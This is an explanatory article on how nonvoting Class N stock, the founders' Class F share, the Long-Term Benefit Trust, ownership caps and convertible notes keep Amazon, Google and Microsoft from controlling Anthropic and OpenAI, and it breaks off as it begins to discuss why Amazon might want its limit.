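# Nonvoting and capped strategic stakes as barriers to acquiring frontier AI labs

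## What a strategic stake is and how ownership differs from control

A strategic stake is a block of shares in a company whose owner also supplies that company, sells its products or competes with it. Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models, have several such shareholders because only a handful of companies can supply the computing power they need. Amazon and Google each own a large part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Each rents computers to the lab it partly owns and sells AI products that compete with the lab's.

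At least on paper, share terms and contracts give the investor a claim on the lab's profits but little of the power over the company that a holding of that size would usually bring.

*Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The figures come from the final prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) of 19 November 2026. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with 27% of the company and OpenAI's nonprofit parent with control, according to Parameter's *Cloud revenue soars but OpenAI deal drags down share price*. OpenAI has since sold more shares, diluting existing holders, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler estimated in 2026 that Microsoft's stake had fallen to 23%.

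| Investor | Lab | Approximate share | Votes | Board rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | None, except where the law requires one | Its shares carry no right to elect directors |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | None, except where the law requires one | Its shares carry no right to elect directors |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27% (October 2025); 23% on Siegler's 2026 estimate | Too few for control, which OpenAI's nonprofit holds | The nonprofit appoints the directors |

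The percentages are not directly comparable. Microsoft's 27% counts the shares that would exist if every convertible holding were converted into stock, while Amazon's 14.6% excludes loans that Amazon has not yet converted. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if those loans were included, so the two largest stakes are closer in size than they appear in the table.

### Money, votes and the board

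An ordinary share combines three rights that can be separated. The holder gets part of any dividends, and part of the price if someone buys the company. The holder can also vote on questions that go to stockholders, such as mergers and changes to the charter. And because stockholders ordinarily elect the directors, the holder has a say in who sits on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and makes most large decisions without a stockholder vote.

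Different classes of stock can separate these rights, and Anthropic has separated them about as fully as a company can. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N stock, which is for strategic partners and carries economic rights but no ordinary vote. It also describes a single founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a class held by a trust that elects a majority of the directors. Neither of these carries economic rights.

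Anthropic's seven founders can outvote everybody else on general matters, although together they own only 12.6% of the company, less than Amazon or Google owns alone, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The same article describes public buyers as accepting "economics without a vote", which is slightly wrong because shares sold to the public carry one vote each. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, but they do have a vote, while Amazon and Google have none.

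The say over the board is usually the most valuable of the three rights to a would-be owner, because a stockholder who can vote on a merger but has no influence over the directors can only accept or refuse the mergers they propose.

### How one company acquires another

Both labs are Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives a buyer two main formal routes. One is to acquire shares, from particular holders or through a public offer to all of them, until the buyer has more than half the votes. Having a majority doesn't by itself change who manages the company. The buyer then has to use its votes to elect new directors, who have to appoint managers who will do what the buyer wants.

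A buyer can also propose a merger, which needs approval first from the target's board and then from the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote. Once approved, the merger binds all shareholders, including those who voted against it and those who had no vote. A hostile buyer generally starts by buying shares instead, because the board can refuse a merger.

A stockholder can also control a company with much less than half the votes, because many small stockholders never vote. If one holder has 30% of the votes and the others together cast less than another 30%, that holder decides every question that needs a simple majority of the votes cast. This is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy in practice without a majority of its votes. Competition authorities test for it and for weaker kinds of influence. A supplier or lender may also get its way because the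 company can't do without it, which no share term can prevent.

US accounting standards use the equity method for holdings that give an investor significant influence over a company but not control. The investor books its share of the company's profit or loss rather than including the whole business in its own accounts. Microsoft treats OpenAI as an equity-method investment in its annual report for the year to June 2026.

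### The devices that separate ownership from control

Labs and their investors use a small set of legal devices, and each of them acts on a different step of the routes above.

- A nonvoting share has a claim on profits and sale proceeds but no vote, except where the law requires one. It blocks the share-buying route at the start: Amazon could double its holding of Class N stock and still cast no vote for a director.
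- An ownership cap is a contractual limit on the percentage of a company that one investor may hold. It stops the investor from accumulating shares at all, whether or not they vote. Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic under terms that emerged from court filings, which WebJosh's *Inside Google's Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic* describes.
- A voting cap limits the votes one holder may cast, however many shares it owns. For decades a German law held every Volkswagen shareholder to 20% of the votes, so that a buyer with half the shares would still have had only a fifth of the say. Such a cap works against de facto control as well as against an outright majority.
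- A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 on notes that convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Until a note converts, the lender owns no share and has no vote, so the note postpones the question of control and leaves the answer to whatever kind of share comes out of it.
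- A board observer attends board meetings without a vote there. Microsoft had one at OpenAI until it gave up the seat in July 2024; Google, on the evidence of the same court filings, had neither an observer nor a director at Anthropic.
- A consent right is a contractual power to veto particular decisions. An investor with a consent right over mergers could stop the sale of a lab to a rival without owning a single voting share.

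Unlike the other devices, observer seats and consent rights increase an investor's power, and an investor can hold them alongside nonvoting stock. Determining whether a nonvoting investor is really passive therefore requires reading the contracts as well as the company's charter.

A second limit of nonvoting stock is that it protects a lab from an investor that tries to take over by buying shares, but not from a merger that the lab's own directors and voting stockholders want. If the people who hold the votes at Anthropic decided to sell the company to Google, Google's lack of votes would not prevent the sale. Only the trust, the other directors or the competition authorities could stand in the way.

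### Why labs take money from their suppliers

The cost of computing power explains most of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The commitments are spread over many years and Anthropic expects to pay for much of them from sales, but the gap is still very large. Much of the spending is also fixed. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the machines.

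Suppliers are a natural source of finance on this scale because part of what they invest comes back to them as sales. Microsoft's funding commitments to OpenAI totalled $13 billion in the autumn of 2025, according to Parameter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) cites Microsoft's quarterly filing to show that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in a single quarter a year later, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft has to pay to build and power the data centres that earn this revenue, but an ordinary investment fund gets nothing comparable from owning the same shares.

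A supplier can also lend its own goods. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on chip equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a clause that bars Anthropic from ever drawing the money as cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting. Anthropic gets to use the chips now and pay later, and Broadcom gets a customer that could otherwise have rented fewer.

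Amazon and Google have another reason to invest, since they resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

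That overlap is one reason a lab might want the money without the votes. Another is its legal form. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

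The public benefit corporation form is weaker protection than it sounds, because the law leaves directors to balance profit against the public benefit. A new controller could elect directors who would lawfully give profit more weight. With the board's support, it could also drop the public benefit status altogether. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company do this through an ordinary charter amendment, which takes a board resolution and a majority of the votes unless the charter requires more. A lab that wants to keep its purpose therefore can't rely on its charter's promise alone and has to care who holds the votes and who picks the directors.

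Anthropic has made roughly this argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes a structure that keeps power with the founders and the trust no matter who buys the most stock, and notes that the company ties this to its safety mission. But the article also mentions that the founders of Meta and Snap hold extra votes, so companies can adopt such a structure without a safety mission. Founders like to keep control, and investors may prefer a stake that gives competition authorities less to object to. The share terms would look much the same under any of these motives, so they are poor evidence of which one mattered.

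Nonvoting stakes have spread beyond the two big cloud investors. Technopolis News reports that at Anthropic's IPO, Google and a group of chip and cloud suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom, agreed to buy $26 billion of the company's nonvoting stock. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion.

### Microsoft's nonvoting stake in Apple

Lichtenberg compares these deals to one from 1997, when Apple was in serious financial trouble and Microsoft, its main competitor in operating systems and a major supplier of software for its computers, bought $150 million of its stock. The joint announcement, preserved in MacTech's *Microsoft and Apple Affirm Commitment to Build Next Generation Software*, described the stock as nonvoting and included several commercial commitments. The companies licensed patents to each other, Microsoft agreed to keep making Office for the Mac, and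 Apple made Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser. Microsoft didn't need a vote to get what it wanted from Apple's products because it got it by contract.

Microsoft's stake in Apple was nonvoting only until Microsoft converted it. Under Apple Computer's *Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement*, Microsoft paid $1,000 for each share of nonvoting preferred stock, which could convert into voting common stock at $16.50 a share. Each preferred share could therefore become about 60.6 common shares, and the whole holding about 9.1 million, or between 6% and 7% of Apple at the time. Microsoft converted the entire holding in 2000 and 2001.

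Anthropic's terms are stricter. Class N stock generally becomes voting stock only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Google can't gain votes by converting its shares, as Microsoft could with its Apple stock. Apple faced less risk in other respects, because Microsoft's percentage stake in Apple was half the size of Google's in Anthropic, and Apple did not depend on Microsoft for the machines it ran on.

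Apple Computer and Microsoft's 1997 *Registration Rights Agreement* let Microsoft require Apple to register the converted shares for public sale after 11 August 2000, or earlier if Apple became insolvent or changed hands. In a takeover, this clause gave Microsoft a way to sell its shares but no power to stop the buyer.

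## Anthropic's nonvoting stock and who holds the votes instead

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only two of which carry a claim on its profits. The company described all five in its first prospectus in October 2026, and the terms are the same in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. The general vote covers matters put to stockholders generally and fills any board seat that no particular class has the right to fill. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, has the right to elect the other directors.

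| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote for the whole class |
| N | Strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote |
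| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Class A and Class N shares differ only in voting and conversion rights, so Amazon would receive the same dividend per share as a public shareholder.

Founders who want to keep control usually take shares with ten or twenty votes each, and their power shrinks as they sell. Anthropic's founders instead have a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much stock the company issues. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, a little under 2% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. The founders would still control the general vote even if they gave away more.

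The share has two weak points. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. It also disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. (Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave its three founders a special class of stock with just under half the votes.) Amazon and Google already held stock without an ordinary vote, so they had no say in creating the class that now controls the general vote, unless a contract gave them one.

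Employees get Class E stock, which has no economic value. They lose it if they go to work for a competitor, according to Rijo, so a rival couldn't collect votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

### Who elects the directors

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects three, and that one of the trust's seats needs a further approval. Since the Class F share outvotes all the Class A stock, the founders choose the other three directors whenever they agree. According to the prospectus, Class A holders generally can't affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google take no part in either election.

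The trust also had four board seats before the listing, but the other three were filled differently. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, a class for outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share now controls the vote for all three seats, so outside investors lost the one seat they had a separate right to fill when the company listed.

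One of the trust's seats was empty at the time because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. The trust can therefore lose its majority in practice if it is slow to fill a vacancy.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. They must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, in advance. Nasdaq normally requires the members of that committee to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which the exchange exempts from the rule.

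Until Anthropic filed its prospectus, it was unclear whether anyone could overrule the trust. loops found that the September charter didn't allow anyone to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, and guessed that any provision for dismantling the trust was in its unpublished founding agreement. Anthropic attached that agreement to the October filing. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E stock votes. If that reading is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less protected against the founders and employees.

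### What Amazon, Google and the other suppliers hold

After the offering, Amazon held 1.94 billion shares (14.6%) and Google held 1.77 billion (13.4%), all of them Class N, as Lichtenberg reported from the final prospectus. Press reports that week gave slightly higher figures, 14.7% and 13.7%, based on the preliminary filing, which assumed a lower price and a smaller offering. The underwriters then bought 147 million extra Class A shares, which reduced Amazon's stake to about 14.4% and Google's to about 13.2%.

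Before the listing, these investors held nonvoting preferred stock and convertible notes. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a quarterly report in which Amazon raised its valuation of its nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic by about $50.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Investors in private companies normally buy preferred stock. If the company fails or sells for a low price, preferred holders usually get their money back before common holders get anything.

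Companies generally convert preferred stock into common stock when they list, since public investors don't want to rank behind an earlier class. That common stock ordinarily has votes. But every share Amazon held after Anthropic's offering was Class N, so its preferred stock must have become nonvoting common stock. The notes that Amazon and Google converted also became nonvoting common stock, Technopolis News reported. Both companies gave up any priority in payment without gaining a vote. Amazon kept some of its notes, and a contract limits how many it can convert.

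In its statement on the closing, Anthropic (2026) reported selling 313,253,007 Class N shares at $83 each in the $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. The seven buyers were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Amazon didn't take part. Google and Nvidia spent $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $2.5 billion for Microsoft, Micron, and TSMC Partners combined.

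Google and AMD had already offered or promised Anthropic some of this money. Zinner points out that Google's purchase halved the $20 billion of further financing it had offered, and that AMD's purchase counted towards its earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock.

Strategic partners hold Class N stock, but Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. This affects the voting arithmetic below.

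### When the law gives Class N a vote

The exception for votes "required by law" mostly covers votes under Section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation statute, which gives holders of a class of stock a separate vote on some charter amendments even when the charter says the class has no vote. They get this vote when an amendment would change the number of shares of the class that the company may issue, change the shares' par value (a nominal amount that rarely matters), or alter the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" to its disadvantage. A company can use its charter to opt out of the separate vote on the number of shares, and companies with several classes commonly do.

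Anthropic would need approval from holders of a majority of the Class N shares to make changes such as halving the dividend on Class N or stopping it from converting into Class A on a sale. Amazon and Google together own about 3.7 billion of these shares, compared with fewer than 200 million for the other six buyers in the private sale and 846.8 million in the fund, so the two could almost certainly decide the result. But a class vote of this kind only lets them block changes, not propose them.

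The Delaware Supreme Court read the rule narrowly in a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, which both have nonvoting stock. The companies had amended their charters to shield executives from some lawsuits. Nonvoting stockholders argued that they should have had a class vote because the amendments took away their right to sue. The court disagreed because that right belonged to every stockholder, not specifically to their class. By the same reasoning, Amazon and Google would probably get no class vote on an amendment that weakened Anthropic's public benefit purpose, since nothing in that purpose is specific to Class N.

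A merger doesn't trigger a statutory class vote either. Nonvoting stock doesn't count towards the stockholder majority that a merger needs, even if the merger eliminates the class. When Time and Warner combined in 1989, the holder of a class of Warner's preferred stock demanded a separate vote because the deal would replace its shares with different ones. The Delaware courts refused because a merger and a charter amendment are separate procedures, and the protections for one don't apply to the other.

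A charter can close that gap. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court gave Avatex's preferred stockholders a vote on a merger because the company's charter protected them against harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N holders get only the votes the law requires, which suggests the charter has no such clause for them. A separate contract could still give one of them a veto.

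Amazon and Google would have one legal remedy, called appraisal, if they disliked the price in a merger. In certain mergers, Delaware lets stockholders who didn't vote in favor, including holders of nonvoting stock, ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and order payment in cash. Appraisal can't stop a merger, but a buyer might hesitate if the owners of more than a quarter of the company could all demand cash at a price set by a judge.

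### What a buyer of Amazon's shares would get

Class N stock generally becomes Class A only when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated party. Amazon therefore can't gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, but an unrelated buyer would have one vote per share.

The seven suppliers paid $83 for a share without a vote, the same price the public paid for a share with one. There is little reason for a discount, because a Class N holder who sells in the market can deliver an ordinary Class A share, and the vote isn't worth much to an investor while the founders hold 50.1%. The suppliers may have had commercial reasons to pay the full price anyway.

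A buyer of Amazon's whole block would own over 14% of Anthropic but have less than 10% of the general vote. These figures are calculated from the share counts in the prospectus and the closing statement.

1. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the company, so there were about 13.29 billion shares in total (1.94 ÷ 0.146). The underwriters' extra 147 million bring this to about 13.43 billion.
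2. Amazon and Google have 3.71 billion Class N shares between them. Google's part of the private sale is already in that figure, and the other six buyers took about 0.19 billion more. Known Class N holdings therefore come to about 3.90 billion.
3. Subtracting them leaves about 9.53 billion Class A shares.
4. After the sale Amazon's block would be Class A as well, making about 11.47 billion. The buyer would own 16.9% of the class (1.94 ÷ 11.47).
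5. The whole class casts only 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer would have about 8.4% (16.9% × 0.499).

The main uncertainty is whether the total in the first step includes the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares. If it does, there are only about 8.69 billion Class A shares before the sale, and the buyer's portion of the general vote rises to 9.1%. Any Class N stock that Microsoft or Nvidia held before the offering would raise it a little further. A reasonable estimate is between 8% and 9.5%.

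The buyer would spend $161 billion at the offer price and still not have enough votes to elect one director against the founders' wishes. If it also bought Google's stake, it would have 14% or 15% of the general vote. Those votes would dilute only the other Class A holders, because the founders would keep their 50.1%.

If the founders deadlock, however, the Class F votes would follow the split among Class A holders, and the buyer of Amazon's block would in effect have 17% or 18% of the vote. The same is true once Class F has expired. That is still a minority, but it could be one of the largest voting blocks in the company.

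### How much of the barrier comes from the nonvoting term

The nonvoting restriction applies directly to Amazon and Google, but it may not be what keeps them from influencing Anthropic's mission. One way to test this is to suppose that Class N had one vote a share, like Class A, and see what would change.

Giving Amazon's and Google's nonvoting shares a vote would change very little with Classes F and T in place. The two companies would together have about 27.6% of the shares with a general vote, and so about 13.8% of that vote. The founders would still win every vote on which they agreed, and the trust would still elect four of the seven directors. Today the nonvoting term matters in practice mainly if the founders deadlock.

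Without Class F, the two companies would have 27.6% of the general vote and a serious chance of influencing the election of three directors, especially if many small shareholders didn't vote. They compete with each other as well as with Anthropic, so they would not necessarily vote together. Even if they did, the trust would keep its majority. Their votes would reach the whole board only if Class T were removed too. If only Class T were removed, the nonvoting term would be the main thing in the share structure that kept them from having a large say over who runs Anthropic.

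The nonvoting term mattered more before the listing, when there was no Class F share and holders of voting preferred stock elected a director of their own. If Amazon's and Google's preferred stock had carried votes, the two companies would have had a strong say in choosing that director. They still couldn't have elected a majority of the board, because the trust already had the right to fill four seats.

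It could matter more again as the founders leave. KSL reports that once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. A buyer with a majority of the general vote could then replace only some of the directors in any one year, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. The prospectus also covers the possibility of someone with no commitment to the mission acquiring the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these leave them a lot of room to favour profit.

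The nonvoting term also has gaps that Classes F and T don't share. It attaches to the share rather than the holder, and Class A stock doesn't convert into anything else, so a Class A share would keep its vote if Amazon bought it on Nasdaq. Limits on such purchases are left to contracts and merger law. The term also doesn't stop an outside buyer, because it ends when the shares change hands. That buyer would still face the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four directors.

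Anthropic could also give Class N stock a vote through an ordinary charter amendment, unless the charter requires more. Class A holders would probably have no separate veto, because Delaware courts generally don't treat a loss of relative power as a change to the rights of a class. The founders and a willing board could therefore give Amazon and Google votes, for instance in exchange for money or computing power that the company badly needed.

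So most of the barrier comes from Classes F and T, and how well it protects the mission depends on who holds those shares. Founders with 50.1% of the general vote can refuse to sell to a company that would abandon safety work, but they can also vote to abandon it themselves. The trust is supposed to be a check on that, but Mowshowitz is sceptical and calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They have plenty of experience running institutions, but none made a career in AI safety research.

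## Ownership caps and convertible notes at Anthropic

Separate contracts limit how much of Anthropic its suppliers Google and Amazon can own, which nonvoting stock alone does not do. Google must stay below 15%, and Amazon's loans to Anthropic stop converting into shares once its stake reaches 12%. Both companies invested partly through convertible notes, so the limits have to cover shares that could be issued later as well as existing ones.

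### How a note with a conversion limit works

A convertible note with a conversion limit goes through these stages:

1. The investor lends the company money. It gets no shares yet, and it ranks ahead of the shareholders if the company fails.
2. An event that the contract names, such as a funding round or a stock-market listing, allows the note to convert. The conversion price determines how many shares the loan can become.
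3. The company adds those shares to any that the investor already owns and works out what percentage of the company the total would be.
4. If the percentage is within the limit, the whole note converts. If it isn't, only as much converts as will fit.
5. The rest remains a loan. Anthropic's contracts put it into a "rollover note", which can convert later if room appears.
6. If there is still no room when the loan falls due, the company repays it in cash.

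Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and a lender owns 50 of them and holds a $200 note that converts at $1 a share. Full conversion would give the lender 250 of 1,200 shares, or 20.8%. If its ownership is capped at 12%, it can take only 79 of the 200 new shares, and the remaining $121 stays as debt. If the company later sells 500 new shares to other people, the lender can convert another $68 into 68 shares. It can also convert more if it sells some of the shares it already owns.

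The company has all the money from the start, whatever the ownership cap. The cap only limits how much of the investment is held as shares at any one time.

### Google's 15% ceiling

Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%, according to court filings reported by Data Center Dynamics. The filings, from the US government's search monopoly case against Google, became public in March 2025. Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to appoint a board observer. It had invested more than $3 billion and was due to invest another $750 million through convertible debt that September.

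The small gap between Google's 14% stake and its 15% cap may explain why the new money was debt. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that month, so $750 million would have bought about 1.2% of the company and put Google at or slightly over its cap. A convertible note let Google invest in 2025 and convert the debt to equity later, when Anthropic would have more shares.

Google's commitments have since grown more than tenfold. Catenaa, a financial news site, puts the total at up to $40 billion, all of it dependent on Anthropic reaching performance milestones. But Rijo, who reviewed the contracts that Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which would leave about $10 billion without such a condition. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't judge how likely it is to receive the conditional money.

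Google had probably paid about half of the $40 billion by the listing. Lichtenberg reports that it had invested about $23 billion by then, including $3 billion to $4 billion from the earlier deals. The remaining $20 billion or so matches the further financing that Zinner describes.

Google also exercised an option to buy $10 billion of Class N stock at the listing. The purchase was part of that further financing, so it did not increase Google's total commitment.

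EconoTimes reported that the purchase agreement allowed Anthropic to sell Google fewer shares and take the rest of the $10 billion as a rollover note if the full purchase would have put Google over a contractual ownership threshold. Anthropic would have received the same amount either way.

The clause had no effect, because $10 billion at $83 a share buys 120.5 million shares and Google bought all of them. Counting only existing shares, the offer price would have had to be as low as about $22 for the purchase to take Google to 15%. The clause looks like a precaution, written before its drafters knew the price or how many notes would have converted by the time of the purchase.

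Google's stake in Anthropic is still capped, now at 14.99%, and Amazon's is capped at 12%, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. Google owned 13.4% after the offering, which left room for about 240 million more shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price. It had invested roughly $30 billion since March 2025, but its percentage fell slightly because Anthropic had issued so many shares to others.

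### Amazon's notes

Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the figure from Amazon's quarterly report. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the notes converted into nonvoting preferred stock in early 2026, after Anthropic's Series G funding round. Amazon then bought another $10 billion of that preferred stock with cash in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. The notes and the cash purchase add up to the $18 billion that Amazon lists as invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

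By the listing, $6.2 billion of the notes remained, convertible into 1.84 billion shares at an average of about $3.37 each. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the final prospectus to value them at $152.8 billion at the offer price, almost 25 times the sum Amazon had lent.

Anthropic issued only 292.8 million of those shares, about 16%, at the offering. The other 1.55 billion remained unissued under rollover notes. If every note had converted, Amazon would have owned about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, without paying anything more.

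Mowshowitz calls the notes "already de facto converted", which is fair in financial terms because their value rises and falls with the share price. The large loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 came from revaluing them upwards. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. However, a note doesn't count as stock, so the 12% limit can keep most of Amazon's claim out of its official stake.

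Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility that opens in stages as it delivers computing capacity. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing. Rijo notes that Anthropic redacted the amounts of capacity involved. Google can hold back money if Anthropic's sales disappoint, while the size of Amazon's facility depends on how quickly Amazon supplies machines.

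### How Amazon can hold 14.6% under a 12% limit

Amazon held 14.6% of the shares outstanding after the offering, but its ownership cap must be measured against a larger share count. Before any of the remaining notes converted, Amazon's former preferred stock already came to about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of those outstanding. If the cap used that count, Amazon could not have received any more shares, yet it received another 292.8 million.

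The timing of the test can't explain this. Anthropic issued more than a billion new shares in the offering and the private sale alongside it, so a test just before those sales would have used a smaller share count and put Amazon at about 16%.

A better explanation is that the limit uses a diluted count, which includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Employees' stock options and unvested share awards make up much of the difference. Amazon converted as much as the limit allowed, so its 1.94 billion shares should be almost exactly 12% of the count the contract uses, which implies a total of about 16.1 billion shares.

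| Count of Anthropic's shares | Shares | Amazon's 1.94 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence after the offering | 13.22 billion | 14.6% |
| Count implied by a full 12% limit | 16.14 billion | 12.0% |
| Existing and promised shares, without Amazon's notes | 16.59 billion | 11.7% |
| Existing and promised shares, with Amazon's notes | 18.14 billion | 10.7% |

The first and last counts come from Cape Fear Advisors, and the other two are calculated from its figures. The implied count is within 3% of the total for existing and promised shares without Amazon's notes. Contracts differ in how they count options, so that total is probably close to the definition in Amazon's agreement. A count that included the notes would have let Amazon convert them into about 240 million more shares than it did. This is all inferred from the numbers, but they don't fit a limit based only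 on existing shares.

(The 13.22 billion shares include those in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. Someone who bought Amazon's whole block would therefore have a little over 9% of the general vote, towards the top of the range estimated earlier.)

Google's cap may use a similar count. If so, Google was at about 11% after the offering and could have acquired many more than the 240 million shares calculated above before reaching the cap.

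The rollover notes can convert at the end of each quarter if Amazon's stake stays within its ownership limit. The 147 million extra shares that the underwriters bought would let Amazon convert notes into about 20 million more shares at the end of December 2026, unless the original share count already included them. For all the notes to convert while Amazon kept its existing shares, the total share count would have to reach about 29 billion, nearly twice the implied count. Anthropic is unlikely to issue that many shares soon, so most of the notes will stay as loans unless Amazon sells stock or lifts the limit.

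### Who can lift the limits

Amazon can waive the limit on its stake in Anthropic. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, "Amazon has elected not to waive it", and Lichtenberg also describes this as Amazon's choice. Technopolis News reports that Amazon could have taken more of the company at the listing.

If Anthropic had wanted protection from Amazon, it probably would not have let Amazon decide when that protection applied. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer that the notes convert, because until they do, it carries them as a liability worth more than $100 billion and has to report a loss whenever their value rises. Those losses came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. They cost Anthropic no cash, but they made a company with positive cash flow look deeply unprofitable.

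The 12% limit is almost certainly Amazon's safeguard, and it does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon, which could waive it on its own and go from 14.6% to 23.6%. The new shares would be Class N, which carry no ordinary vote, so the limit isn't what keeps Amazon from control. A waiver would mainly hurt the other shareholders, whose percentages would all fall. Google's would drop from 13.4% to about 12%.

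It is less clear which company wanted Google's cap. The 2025 court filings described what Google was allowed to own, which sounds like a restriction that Anthropic imposed. Anthropic had good reason to limit the stake of a competitor that also supplied its computers. But Google had its own reasons to keep its stake small while the government was asking a court to break up parts of its business. The rollover clause would suit either company, since it keeps Google under the threshold without costing Anthropic any money.

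Google and Anthropic could presumably change the cap if both agreed. Anthropic's managers would make that decision for the company, or its board, where the trust elects the majority. If Google can lift the cap alone, as Amazon can lift its own, neither company's limit is much of an obstacle to a larger stake. If Google needs Anthropic's consent, the cap does protect the lab, though Anthropic's board could give it up in a negotiation over money or computing power.

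The 14.99% figure doesn't settle the matter. Delaware law restricts mergers between a listed company and anyone who acquires 15% of its voting stock without the board's prior approval, and lawyers often write 14.99% into contracts to keep an investor below that threshold. Class N stock has no ordinary vote, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to Google, and the number may simply be a drafting habit.

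### Why Amazon might want a limit

Amazon hasn't given a public reason for keeping the limit, so the explanations below are inferences.

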